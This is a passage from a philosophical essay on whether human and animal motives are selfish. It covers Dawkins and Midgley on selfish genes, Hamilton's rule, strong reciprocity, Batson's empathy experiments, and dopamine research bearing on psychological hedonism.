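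It is a mistake to treat the "as if" as a description of the mechanism. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social systems within a species results from one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Symons compared this to a chess program consisting only of the instruction to win. That instruction describes the purpose of a chess program well, but a computer given nothing else could not make a move. Symons conceded that anthropologists of this school had sometimes done better than conventional social scientists, which he attributed to their more accurate, though usually unstated, assumptions about human nature.

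### People who do want descendants

Some people may still want descendants for their own sake. Tooby and Cosmides thought that a goal like having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system, and Hagen argued that nobody can maximise their fitness because nobody can calculate it in advance. These are good reasons to doubt that a mind could be guided by such a goal alone, but not to doubt that a person could have it as one want among others. Investors, for example, want the highest return they can get, even though they cannot calculate it in advance.

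The psychologist David Buss argued that if men had the goal of maximising their fitness, they would all be queuing to donate to sperm banks. This is a strong argument against the idea that men in general have this goal, but it also describes what a man who did want descendants would do. Donation offers descendants without sex, family life or any contact with the children, so it removes nearly every other reason people have children. A man who sought out every clinic that would take him, turned down payment, and didn't care whether he ever met the children would be giving good evidence that he wanted descendants. Adoption offers a child to bring up who is not a genetic descendant, so someone who would be just as happy to adopt wants to be a parent rather than to leave descendants.

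Even the eager donor might want descendants for the sake of something else. He may think that they will carry on his name or that his religion requires them, or he may enjoy the idea of having outdone other men. We would have to find out whether he lost interest once he learned that the children would never bear his name, or that his religion didn't require them. He would also have to know what donation involves, since a man who has never heard of sperm banks might want descendants and still not donate.

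Even when someone really does want descendants, that is different from wanting fitness in the biologist's sense. Inclusive fitness also counts other relatives, and a niece is half as closely related to someone as their own child is. A person who wanted inclusive fitness for its own sake should be as pleased if their efforts led to two extra nieces as if they had one extra daughter. It would be surprising to meet anyone who felt that way, even among people with very large families.

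## The claim that helping others is really selfish

An animal that gives up food or safety for others should leave fewer descendants than one that keeps them, so generosity ought to die out. Yet people and many other animals help each other, sometimes sacrificing a great deal. If selection has preserved this behaviour, the behaviour must have benefited the helpers' genes, and several writers have concluded that helpers are really looking after themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin, who wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed".

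A careful defender of this view would cite both how helping originated and whom people help and when, since selection should have influenced these too. People tend to help relatives more than strangers, and those who return favours more than those who don't. Many are also more generous when somebody is watching. Someone who secretly calculated the benefit to their own genes would behave in much the same way. The helper may sincerely feel love or pity, but on this view people have such feelings only because the feelings benefit their genes, so the helper is really selfish.

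The claim that helping others is really selfish adds a step to the fitness inference. Concluding that a person helps selfishly because a gene for helping has spread requires assuming both that whatever benefits the gene benefits the person carrying it and that the person helps for the sake of that benefit. Either assumption can be false. A gene can spread by making its carrier sacrifice herself for relatives who have copies of it, and a father who raises his own fitness by feeding his child may be thinking only of the child.

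### What "selfish" means when said of genes

*The Selfish Gene* (1976), by the biologist Richard Dawkins, was largely an attempt to explain why individual animals are so often unselfish, though many people think it argues that helping others is really selfish. A "selfish" gene can produce a devoted mother because genes that make mothers care for their young tend to survive in the bodies of those young, whereas genes that make mothers neglect them tend to be lost when the infants die.

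In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley fiercely attacked Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. She wrote that genes cannot be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous", because selfishness requires a self and DNA has none. She accused Dawkins of believing that human emotions are exclusively self-interested and of attributing motives to genes to support this belief. Without those motives, she argued, he could not get from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish". Even a robin that drives intruders from its territory isn't selfish in the ordinary sense, she argued, because it just wants the place clear and doesn't weigh their claims against its own.

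Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, replied that Midgley had ignored his definitions of altruism and selfishness. He called an entity altruistic if it behaves so as to increase another's welfare (its chances of survival) at the expense of its own. Selfish behaviour has the opposite effect. By this definition, even an oak could be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared nearby saplings from harmful shade. Dawkins added that, as far as he knew anything about human psychology, he doubted that our emotional nature was fundamentally selfish.

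Dawkins was right about the definition, and *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, a later assessment of the exchange, agrees with him. But Midgley had also quoted a sentence from his opening pages that urges readers to teach generosity and altruism "because we are born selfish". Times Higher Education's *The Solitary Self*, a review of one of her later books, quotes another passage, in which the ruthless selfishness of genes "will usually give rise to selfishness in individual behaviour". "Born selfish" is hard to read in the technical sense, since people teach children generosity partly to change what the children care about. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition, Dawkins called the phrase misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence.

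Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, apologised for losing her temper but maintained that "selfish" was a bad choice of word. Physicists can safely talk about the "charm" of a particle because nobody will think that the particle is charming. But statements about selfishness usually make sense in the everyday meaning too, and sound like familiar cynicism about people. She noted that "ruthless selfishness" appears on page 2 of Dawkins's book but is not defined until page 4. She would have preferred "self-replicating" or "competitive", either of which would have made it harder to draw conclusions about motives.

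### Biological and psychological altruism

A behaviour is biologically altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. A person is psychologically altruistic if they intrinsically want someone else to fare well, whatever the effect on fitness. Psychological egoists hold that people intrinsically want only their own good. Psychological hedonists are egoists who identify that good with pleasure and the absence of pain.

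All four combinations are possible:

| | Wants another's welfare for its own sake | Has no such want |
|---|---|---|
| Biologically altruistic | A woman gives up having children to raise her orphaned nephews, because she loves them | A childless man drowns while saving a stranger's child, having jumped in only to become a hero |
| Not biologically altruistic | A father feeds his own child because he cares about the child | A large fish spares the small fish that cleans its teeth, and comes back for another cleaning |

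One of Dawkins's examples is the cleaner fish, which is often about the size of the normal prey of the large fish it cleans. The large fish gives up a meal by letting the cleaner go. But if both fish keep to the same places, the large fish can return to a reliable cleaner, which benefits it more than the meal would. Neither fish has to calculate this or even remember past favours.

Biologists judge whether a behaviour is altruistic by its effect on reproduction over a lifetime, because what looks like a sacrifice may bring benefits later. *Altruism across disciplines* (Clavien and Chapuisat, 2012) gives the example of male spiders and mantises that let the female eat them during or after mating. If food is scarce and a male is unlikely to find another mate, he may leave more offspring this way than by escaping, in which case his behaviour is not biologically altruistic.

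In a 1992 paper on evolutionary and psychological definitions of altruism, the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that either altruistic or selfish motives can produce biologically altruistic behaviour, so neither kind of altruism can be inferred from the other. He also noted that evolutionary definitions use motives as a metaphor, comparing the outcome of selection to the decision of a selfish or altruistic person. Treating an organism as if it maximised its fitness is the same kind of metaphor.

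Some philosophers think the origin of a want is relevant to whether it is altruistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz propose that a want for another's welfare has a taint of egoism if the person acquired it through reward. They still count it as altruism, but of a "non-classical" kind. Suppose a girl came to care about her little brother because her parents praised her whenever she was kind to him. If she now protects him even when nobody will ever know, she is not after praise, though the history of her want may be egoistic.

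### Hamilton's rule with and without motives

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton showed when selection will favour helping a relative at one's own expense. His rule is

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely they are related. One can measure b and c in expected offspring. Suppose that a woman gives her brother food in a bad year, and that on average this costs her one child and allows him to have three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is greater than 1, so selection favours the gift. If he were her half-brother, r would be 0.25 and rb only 0.75, and selection would oppose it.

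The reason is easier to see if we count copies of a gene. Suppose the woman has one copy of a rare gene that inclines its carriers to help their siblings. Each of her children would have a one-half chance of inheriting it, so having one child fewer means half a copy fewer on average. Her brother also has a one-half chance of carrying the gene, so each of his children has a one-quarter chance. His three extra children therefore add three-quarters of a copy on average. The net result is an average gain of a quarter of a copy, even though the woman has one child fewer.

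The calculation does not include her reasons for helping. She may love her brother and want him to eat, or she may not care about him much but want to avoid the guilt she would feel if he went hungry. An organism with no motives might make the same sacrifice for a sibling. In each case r is 0.5, b is 3 and c is 1, so the helper's inclusive fitness rises by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Selection will not favour any of the three over the others as long as they help on the same occasions and at the same cost. In practice, different motives might lead to slightly different behaviour, and Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober later used that possibility to argue that selection would favour some altruistic motives.

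The woman's inclusive fitness went up, but that does not show that she was selfish. Selection favours inherited dispositions only when they tend to spread the genes behind them. If that were enough to make a disposition selfish, even the most devoted love would be selfish, and calling the woman selfish would no longer describe what she wants.

The rule also weakens the argument from favouritism. Selection should favour helping a brother more readily than a stranger, and it could do this by making people love their brothers more. Partiality towards relatives is therefore not evidence of a hidden calculation. Being more generous in front of an audience is better evidence of a selfish motive, because a person who cared only about the recipient would have no reason to give more when watched.

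One could distinguish love from fear of guilt by offering the woman a pill that prevents guilt. If she wanted only to avoid guilt, she could take the pill and keep the food. If she loved her brother, the pill would not give her what she wanted.

### Strong reciprocity

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a motive as if it explained why a behaviour evolved. The main dispute about this concerns experiments in which people play games for money. Many players give some of their money to anonymous strangers when they have nothing to gain. Many also pay to punish players who take advantage of the group, and some do so as bystanders who have lost nothing. Economists and anthropologists call this "strong reciprocity", a disposition to reward cooperators and punish cheats at one's own expense.

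Scott-Phillips and colleagues argue that advocates of strong reciprocity have answered the question of why cooperation evolved by describing a mechanism. Strong reciprocity may well explain why a player pays to punish a cheat. But punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so one still has to ask why selection would produce people disposed to do it. Saying that people cooperate because they are strong reciprocators only restates that question.

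Advocates' own wording has encouraged this criticism. Clavien and Chapuisat quote a 2003 paper in which the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher define altruism by behaviour rather than psychology, but on the same page explain the behaviour by people's "altruistic motives". Another team called punishment altruistic in the biological sense, because it costs the punisher something and leads cheats to behave better towards others. But the punishers lost money, whereas biologists mean a cost in survival and reproduction. A player who loses five dollars may not lose any fitness, and might even gain some if punishing earned a useful reputation outside the laboratory.

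Clavien and Chapuisat suggest two further terms for what these experiments measure. Behavioural altruism is benefiting others at some cost to oneself, with no foreseeable compensation. Preference altruism is acting on a preference for others' interests at some cost to oneself, whatever the reason for that preference. A man who punishes cheats because he enjoys seeing them suffer could be a behavioural altruist without being a psychological one.

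Advocates of strong reciprocity can reply that they do have an evolutionary explanation. They have built models in which cooperative and uncooperative strategies compete over many generations, and each generation copies the strategies that did best in the one before. In reasonably realistic conditions, the altruistic strategies spread and remain stable. Uncooperative ones often die out or cause the whole system to collapse. If these models are sound, the advocates offer more than a proximate mechanism, and critics have to engage with the models.

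Modellers usually interpret these models as cultural evolution, in which people imitate whoever is doing well. A strategy can spread this way without giving anyone more children, and whether that counts as an ultimate explanation is part of the dispute. A strategy in these models is also only a rule about when to cooperate or punish, so the modeller does not have to specify whether a punisher wants justice, revenge or the approval of the group.

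Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, describes two camps. One, named after the biologist Stuart West, accuses advocates of strong reciprocity of confusing proximate with ultimate causes. The other, named after Kevin Laland, is more sympathetic to them. According to Vromen, the advocates assume that the two kinds of cause act in sequence. For example, once enough people in a group punish cheats, cheating is no longer an advantage, and later generations will contain more cooperators. The disposition to punish is both a proximate cause of each punishment and part of the environment in which cooperation evolves. Vromen recommends using "proximate" and "ultimate" only for kinds of explanation, and finding other words for kinds of causes.

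Calcott (2013), in *Why the Proximate-Ultimate Distinction Is Misleading, and Why It Matters*, doubts that the distinction is a good guide to the evolution of cooperation. These doubts are justified insofar as a critic cannot dismiss a theory just by labelling its central mechanism proximate. The critic must also check whether the theory's advocates explain how the mechanism arose and how it affected later selection. Scott-Phillips and colleagues are still right that naming the mechanism does not, by itself, explain either.

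### Batson's experiments on empathy

Experiments might show why a particular person helps, which evolutionary models cannot do. The psychologist Daniel Batson ran the best-known series, studying what people do when they feel empathy. By empathy he meant sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone who is suffering, rather than feeling upset or alarmed oneself. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy makes people want the sufferer's welfare for its own sake.

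It is fairly clear that people who feel empathy help more. Many of the early studies were small, but a preregistered study by McAuliffe and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tested 680 people online in 2018 and strongly supported the link. Egoists can accept this, because people who feel empathy may find watching someone suffer especially unpleasant and help in order to stop feeling bad. The London Review of Books' *Unto Others* mentions another possibility, that society has taught people to take pleasure in the happiness of others.

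In an experiment published in 1981, Batson and his colleagues tested whether people help others in order to relieve their own distress. Female students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. It was in fact a recording of an actress. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

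The researchers had some observers read a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests closely resembled their own, which tends to increase empathy, and had others read one in which they were very different. The researchers also let some observers leave at once if they refused to help, while others would have to watch eight more trials. An observer who wanted only to end her own distress should help less often when she could leave. One who wanted Elaine to stop suffering should help in either case, because leaving would not end Elaine's suffering.

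There were 11 women in each group. The table gives the percentage who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Could leave at once | 18% | 91% |
| Had to watch eight more trials | 64% | 82% |

Women with little empathy helped much less often when leaving was easy, as one would expect if they were mainly trying to escape an unpleasant sight, while women with more empathy helped no less often. The groups were very small, but Batson's team found the same pattern in several other experiments that changed the person in need and the way escape was made easy.

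There was one exception, which the researchers had predicted. When they told observers that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even people with high empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with an intrinsic want for Elaine's welfare, since someone can really want something and still act on a stronger want. Sesardic (1999), in *Altruism*, gives a more ordinary example. He might play tennis instead of volunteering at his daughter's school, but he would give up the game for an emergency there. But an egoist would also have predicted that people would avoid painful shocks, so this experiment does not favour either view.

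#### Helping when nobody will know

People might also help because they fear what others will think of them. In a 1986 experiment, participants read notes by a lonely first-year student called Janet Arnold and then unexpectedly had a chance to befriend her. The researchers told some of them to imagine how Janet felt, and others to concentrate objectively on how she communicated. They also varied whether a refusal would be secret. Some participants' notes and replies were in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. The others knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out if they refused.

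People with high empathy offered Janet more time than people with low empathy did, whether or not others would know about a refusal. If they had been motivated by fear of disapproval, they should have offered more only when others would know. Concern for reputation therefore does not explain this difference, though it may well explain a lot of generosity elsewhere.

#### Sober and Wilson's objection

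In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson argued that Batson had eliminated some egoistic explanations but that others survived. Sesardic quotes their verdict that observation and experiment "have not decided the question", and that more experiments of the same type were unlikely to. Someone who felt deeply for Elaine, for instance, might expect to go on thinking about her after leaving the room, and take the shocks to avoid the memory. Egoists of this kind would help whether or not they were free to leave, just as altruists would.

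Batson replied that Sober and Wilson had proposed only explanations that experiments had already ruled out, and that they should withdraw their verdict unless they could find a plausible one. His case became stronger in 2009, when Stocks and colleagues varied how easily participants thought they could put the person in need out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected this to be easy.

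Sesardic thinks that Sober and Wilson were too pessimistic. Sober had told him that some of the hypotheses Batson refuted were not very plausible to begin with. Sesardic granted this, but replied that others were respectable and that nobody could have known beforehand how the experiments would turn out. Sesardic seems right. An egoist can always suggest another hidden benefit, but each suggestion leads to its own predictions, and those Batson's group tested have mostly failed.

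#### What the experiments have not excluded

Researchers have yet to test systematically the suggestion that people help because they fear divine punishment. A sealed envelope would not hide a refusal from an all-knowing God, and a believer might think that God is particularly displeased when people ignore those they pity. Researchers could test whether empathy increases helping just as much among people who don't believe in such a God.

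Other critics have argued that empathy blurs the boundary between oneself and the other person, so that helping them is a way of helping oneself. In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues measured this sense of oneness by asking people to choose a pair of overlapping circles to represent a relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we". They concluded that oneness, not empathy, led people to help. Batson's group found problems with their methods and, in experiments designed to avoid those problems, found that empathy did play a part. A person can also feel very close to someone without believing that they are the same person, and the women who offered to change places with Elaine must have known that she was someone else.

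A more serious difficulty is that refuting egoism would not establish altruism. Someone might take Elaine's place because she wants to do her duty, or to follow a norm she learned as a child. Batson acknowledged in 2011 that there was no clear evidence about whether people want to uphold moral principles for their own sake. He still concluded, tentatively, that empathy produces altruistic wants, because no known egoistic explanation fitted the results. That conclusion is premature if wanting to follow a norm would explain the results equally well. To tell this motive from altruism, an experimenter would need a case in which the norm forbids what would be best for the sufferer.

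Some helping may not come from any intrinsic want. The psychologists Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argue that people who were rewarded for helping in the past sometimes keep helping out of habit after the rewards have stopped.

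## The claim that animals and people want only pleasure

Several of the selfish motives that Batson tried to rule out were desires for a feeling, such as relief from distress. Psychological hedonists think such desires explain everything people do, so that people want food, money or a friend's recovery only as means to their own pleasure or to the absence of pain. The view extends easily to any animal that can want things. In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) considers hedonism the most plausible form of egoism, because it is hard to see why anyone would want wealth or power unless they expected it to feel good.

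Hedonism is easily confused with a weaker view. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1780 that nature has placed mankind "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", and most readers take him to mean that people aim only at pleasure. Garson points out that pleasure could also govern people by strengthening some of their wants and weakening others, whatever the wants are for. He calls the usual reading inferential hedonism, because it implies that people work out what will please them and want it for that reason. Under his alternative, reinforcement hedonism, an intrinsic want persists only if the person gets pleasure from satisfying it or from imagining it satisfied. For example, a monk who never has sex may still want it all his life because he enjoys thinking about it.

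Only inferential hedonism is a claim about what people want for its own sake. If reinforcement hedonism is true, the monk wants sex, and pleasure explains why he still wants it. Reinforcement hedonism equally allows him to want a friend to recover for the friend's sake. Anyone who infers that people want only pleasure from the premise that pleasure reinforces all their wants is making the reward inference, which needs further argument.

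### Morillo's argument from the reward event

Neuroscience seems to support the claim that animals and people want only pleasure. Suppose that an animal learns to want things only when getting them sets off a certain event in its brain. Food, water and company all set it off, and if a flashing light did too, the animal would learn to want flashing lights. This could be taken to show that the animal never cared about the food and wanted only the brain event.

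The philosopher Carolyn Morillo gave a careful version of this argument in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990). It does not rest on the history of learning alone, because it also gives pleasure a place among the present causes of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out its main steps:

- Desires explain actions, and the explanation is informative. A desire therefore cannot simply be a disposition to act, and must be a separate state that causes the action.
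- Together with beliefs, the cause of action is the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, by a group of brain structures known as the reward system.
- Episodes of pleasure are these same releases of dopamine.
- Pleasure therefore does the work of desire, and desires are episodes of pleasure.

Hedonists often say that pleasure "underlies" people's other motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of hedonism says they must explain what this means literally, so that it is clear what evidence would confirm it. Morillo's theory meets that demand by specifying a brain event and what it does, and the theory could turn out to be false.

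But these steps establish what a desire is, and hedonism is a claim about what animals and people desire. Even if the pleasant thought that gets someone down to the lake is a desire, it may be a desire for a swim rather than for pleasure. To reach hedonism, one has to add that things are attractive only because of pleasure. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), counts Morillo among those who hold that pleasure is a felt quality of some experiences and is attractive in itself. If that view is right, the swim attracts only because of the pleasure that comes with it.

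Carruthers agrees that pleasure is part of desire but draws a different conclusion. When someone considers an option, brain networks that assess value respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how the person represents the option. He thinks pleasure represents value, much as other sensory qualities represent features of the world, and that it can do so unconsciously, as when the gut signals the arrival of sugar and fat. According to a publisher's description of his earlier book, *Human Motives* (Akademika), hedonism follows if pleasure is an intrinsically good property of experience. But if pleasure represents its object as good, people can be moved by a friend's recovery or by duty, and the pleasure they feel at the prospect makes these things seem worth pursuing.

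So even someone who accepts everything Morillo says about dopamine needs a theory of pleasure before concluding that people want only pleasure. Carruthers's theory is at least as plausible as hers, since we usually seem to take pleasure in something, such as the water or the news.

### Butler's reply

An older objection comes from the English clergyman Joseph Butler, whose sermons appeared in 1726. Butler thought that hedonists misunderstood how pleasure relates to desire, because people usually get pleasure from obtaining something they already wanted. In a passage that Garson quotes, he wrote that there "could not be this pleasure, were it not for that prior suitableness" between object and passion. A football supporter is delighted when her team wins, but she would have felt no pleasure if she hadn't cared who won, so it is odd to say that she wanted the win only for the pleasure.

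Butler also pointed to revenge. A vengeful person wants someone else to suffer, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this desire is neither benevolent nor self-interested.

Butler's argument is strong for pleasures like the supporter's, but it does not cover all pleasures. Sugar tastes good to a newborn who has never wanted it, and a warm room can be pleasant to someone who hadn't noticed being cold. A hedonist can say that wants begin with pleasures like these. The philosopher Elliott Sober raised another difficulty in a 1992 paper on Butler. A hungry man wants bread before he enjoys eating it, but he may want the bread because he wants the enjoyment, so the order of events does not show which want is intrinsic.

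Sober's point has less force against the football example. The supporter may have taken up football because she thought it would be fun, but she now cares about the result, and it pleases her because she wants it. If she wanted only pleasure, a false report of victory would do just as well, provided she never learned it was false. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment (1974) generalises this test. The machine would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, and they would believe it was all real. Many people say they would refuse to be connected, which suggests that they want to do things and not only to feel as if they had. Their refusal is not decisive, because a hedonist can reply that they find the thought of the machine unpleasant now or don't trust it to work.

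Some people also seem to want things they don't expect to enjoy. Garson mentions some patients with Parkinson's disease who compulsively want more L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, although they don't enjoy it much and may know this. But the neuroscientist Kent Berridge told him of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while believing it would bring no pleasure. Garson thinks only such a case would decisively refute hedonism. This standard is too strict, since a person could expect some pleasure from a thing and still want it mainly for other reasons.

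### Schroeder's opposite conclusion

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder starts from much the same neuroscience as Morillo. He agrees with her that the dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of action, pleasure and much of the thinking that goes with desire. But he argues that the system itself is a learning system, and that pleasure is only one of its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that to desire a thing is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

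The kind of learning he has in mind compares what an animal expected with what it got. Let V be the reward the animal expects from an action, and r the reward it receives. The difference is the prediction error:

δ = r − V.

The animal then adjusts its expectation by some fraction α of the error:

new V = V + αδ.

Suppose a rat expects 4 units of reward from pressing a lever and gets 10, and α is 0.5. The error is 6, so the expectation rises to 7. If the rat gets 10 again, the error is 3 and the expectation rises to 8.5. As the expectation approaches 10, the errors shrink and the rat stops learning.

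These equations don't explain why the food was worth 10. Some feature of the rat's brain must make getting food count for a lot and getting sawdust count for nothing, and Schroeder locates the desire in that feature. In a later book, quoted in Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), he and Nomy Arpaly write that to want something intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward", where P is the state of affairs wanted. Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back to match his partner and sees her smile. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile or, more plausibly, the approval it expressed.

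On this theory, Juan's reward system makes approval the thing he wants. The learning signal registers that he has got it, but he need not want the signal itself, just as a football team need not want the number on the scoreboard. The same dopamine system that led Morillo towards hedonism therefore supports a view on which people can want all kinds of things for their own sake. Pleasure could be one of them, if the brain also treats it as a reward, but it has no special status.

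The theory also threatens Garson's reinforcement hedonism. Garson acknowledges that his view would be in trouble if pleasure and the reinforcement of wants turned out to be separate effects of one cause, which is roughly what Schroeder believes.

#### What Schroeder's theory gets wrong about hunger

Schroeder's theory has the odd consequence that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way. Its treatment of hunger is harder to accept. According to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder counts a want for food as merely instrumental because it comes and goes with appetite. He thinks it serves a standing, unconscious want to keep blood sugar and other bodily levels near their set points. The review objects that this is surely not what a hungry child reaching for a roll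 wants for its own sake.

The objection is right. Keeping blood sugar steady is a function of hunger, and parts of the child's brain monitor blood sugar without the child knowing. Hagen made the same point about women, who can find symmetry attractive without wanting good genes. Schroeder's theory avoids making pleasure the object of every want, but in this case it mistakes a biological function for the object.

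Pober instead objects that Schroeder picked the wrong part of the learning process. Schroeder and Arpaly identify wants with how the brain treats a thing once it arrives, which corresponds to r, while Pober identifies them with what the brain expects, which corresponds to V. He describes Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries some at a dinner party out of politeness and loves them. If wants depend on r, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs before she tasted them, which is hard to believe. Pober's view avoids this because her brain didn't yet expect frog legs to be rewarding.

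The difference matters for addiction. In long-term addicts, the brain consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Schroeder and Arpaly treat this as a false prediction, not a stronger want, so they argue that addicts are less responsible for acting on it. On Pober's theory, the inflated prediction is part of what the addict wants.

The review also criticizes Schroeder for dismissing hedonism too quickly. It cites the philosopher Moritz Schlick, who explained action by the pleasure a person takes now in a prospect, whether selfish or unselfish. This theory is more credible than the idea that people always calculate their future pleasure. But it allows someone to be moved by the prospect of another person's happiness, so it no longer implies that people want only pleasure.

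### Rats that pressed a lever for electric current

Experimenters can learn more about what an animal wants by separating the things it might want than philosophers can by arguing over what a reward system is.

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner published an experiment in which they implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and gave each rat a lever. Pressing it passed a weak current through the electrode and did nothing else. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain, spent between 75 and 92 per cent of their time pressing. When the researchers switched off the current, the share fell to about a fifth or less. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press for either food or stimulation, and some chose stimulation so persistently that they ate too little to survive.

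The rate at which the rats pressed does not show why they pressed. It looks like excellent evidence for hedonism because they worked harder for the current than for anything else, even though it brought no food, water or company. The current may have felt good, so they wanted more. But it may instead have produced a strong urge to press again without feeling good, which would help explain why they gave up so soon after it stopped. Or it may simply have strengthened the movement that came before it. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested stimulation of the hypothalamus that made rats eat greedily. While the current was on, the rats showed no more signs of enjoying sugar than usual.

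Even if the rats wanted the current for the way it felt, it wouldn't follow that a rat without an electrode, pressing a lever for food, is using the food to get the same feeling. A rat with an electrode has come across something new and may have acquired a new want, as the Efe did when tobacco reached them.

### Liking without dopamine

Morillo's argument depends on dopamine release being the same thing as pleasure. When she wrote, the evidence for this was that the two tend to occur together and that drugs or electrodes that stimulate the reward system cause pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would expect the same evidence if dopamine were merely a normal cause of pleasure. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to remove the dopamine and test whether pleasure still occurs.

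Berridge and Terry Robinson reported such an experiment in 1998. They measured pleasure by the faces that rats make. A rat protrudes its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes sugar solution, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes bitter quinine. The researchers destroyed the rats' dopamine neurons with a toxin, which removed up to about 99 per cent of the dopamine from the striatum, a large structure that receives most of the reward system's output. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet they made the same appreciative faces as before when sugar solution reached their tongues.

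Berridge and Robinson concluded that "liking" and "wanting" are different processes, and that dopamine is needed for wanting. Liking seems to depend more on opioids and cannabis-like chemicals that the brain makes. Their conclusion relies on the faces rats make when they taste food being a sign of pleasure. There is some doubt about this, because rats whose forebrain has been disconnected still make many of these faces. But drugs that change how much people enjoy food tend to change the rats' faces too, so the faces are probably a reasonable guide to pleasure.

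If they are, dopamine release is not pleasure, and Morillo's argument fails at its third step. Hedonism could still be true. A hedonist can say that the rats would have wanted pleasure if they could have wanted anything, and that the toxin destroyed the mechanism for pursuing it. But the hedonist can no longer point to dopamine whenever an animal pursues something and say that this is the pleasure the animal wants.

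Other findings suggest that dopamine does not signal only one thing. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article cites a finding that 14 per cent of dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to unpleasant things such as pain, at least while the animal seems to have some chance of controlling them. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right for water depending on the sound they heard. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse made a movement that was not yet predictable from the sound. The response shrank as the movement became routine, and it didn't depend on how valuable the outcome was. The signal appears to strengthen whatever the animal repeatedly does in a given situation.

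In another mouse experiment from the same year, Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that different dopamine neurons are tuned to rewards of different sizes and delays. Together, these neurons provide something like a map of which rewards are likely and when.

These results make it hard to identify one reward event behind everything an animal learns. They do not show that a want can arise without reward, because Greenstreet's signal may strengthen a habit rather than a want. But anyone who argues that animals want "the dopamine" now has to say which dopamine signal they mean and why an animal would want it.

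### Wanting salt for the first time

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge tested whether animals pursue only things that have given them pleasure before. They used rats that had never been short of salt. Each time a lever slid into the cage, a tube delivered a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth a few seconds later. The rats hated it and soon learned to turn away from the lever. A different lever came before a sugar solution, and the rats approached that one and nibbled it.

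The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt deficiency. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, and sniffed and nibbled it about as eagerly as they did the sugar lever. They had only ever associated the salt lever with something disgusting, and they had not tasted salt in their new condition before or during the test.

Past pleasure cannot explain this, because salt at that strength had never given the rats any. The change makes more sense if the brain works out how rewarding a thing is from the current state of the body. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, argue that animals have no alternative. No outside source awards a wild animal points for eating an apple, so it has to infer the value of the apple from its taste and from its own needs. They draw on a model in which reward is the amount by which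 an outcome brings the body closer to its set points:

reward = distance before − distance after.

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its distance from the set points is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces this distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, so the reward is 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, so the reward is 0.53. The animal should therefore drink first. For a rat with enough salt, more salt increases the distance, so the reward is negative. Once the rat is short of salt, the same salt solution has a positive reward, even though the rat has learned nothing new about the lever.

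The experiment is a problem for the view that pleasure must first reinforce every learned want. A hedonist can still suggest that the rats' need for salt made the thought of salt pleasant as soon as the lever appeared. Carruthers would probably accept that description, since he thinks the brain values every option this way. But this pleasure occurs while the rat is responding to the lever, and it doesn't settle whether the rat wants the salt or a pleasant experience of salt.

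The rats also may not have wanted salt in the full sense. Nibbling a metal lever does not get a rat salt, and a rat that does it may be drawn to the lever without having any goal in mind. Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks for this reason. He means a pull towards something, which may operate without any belief about what the thing will lead to.

### Pressing for food and pressing from habit

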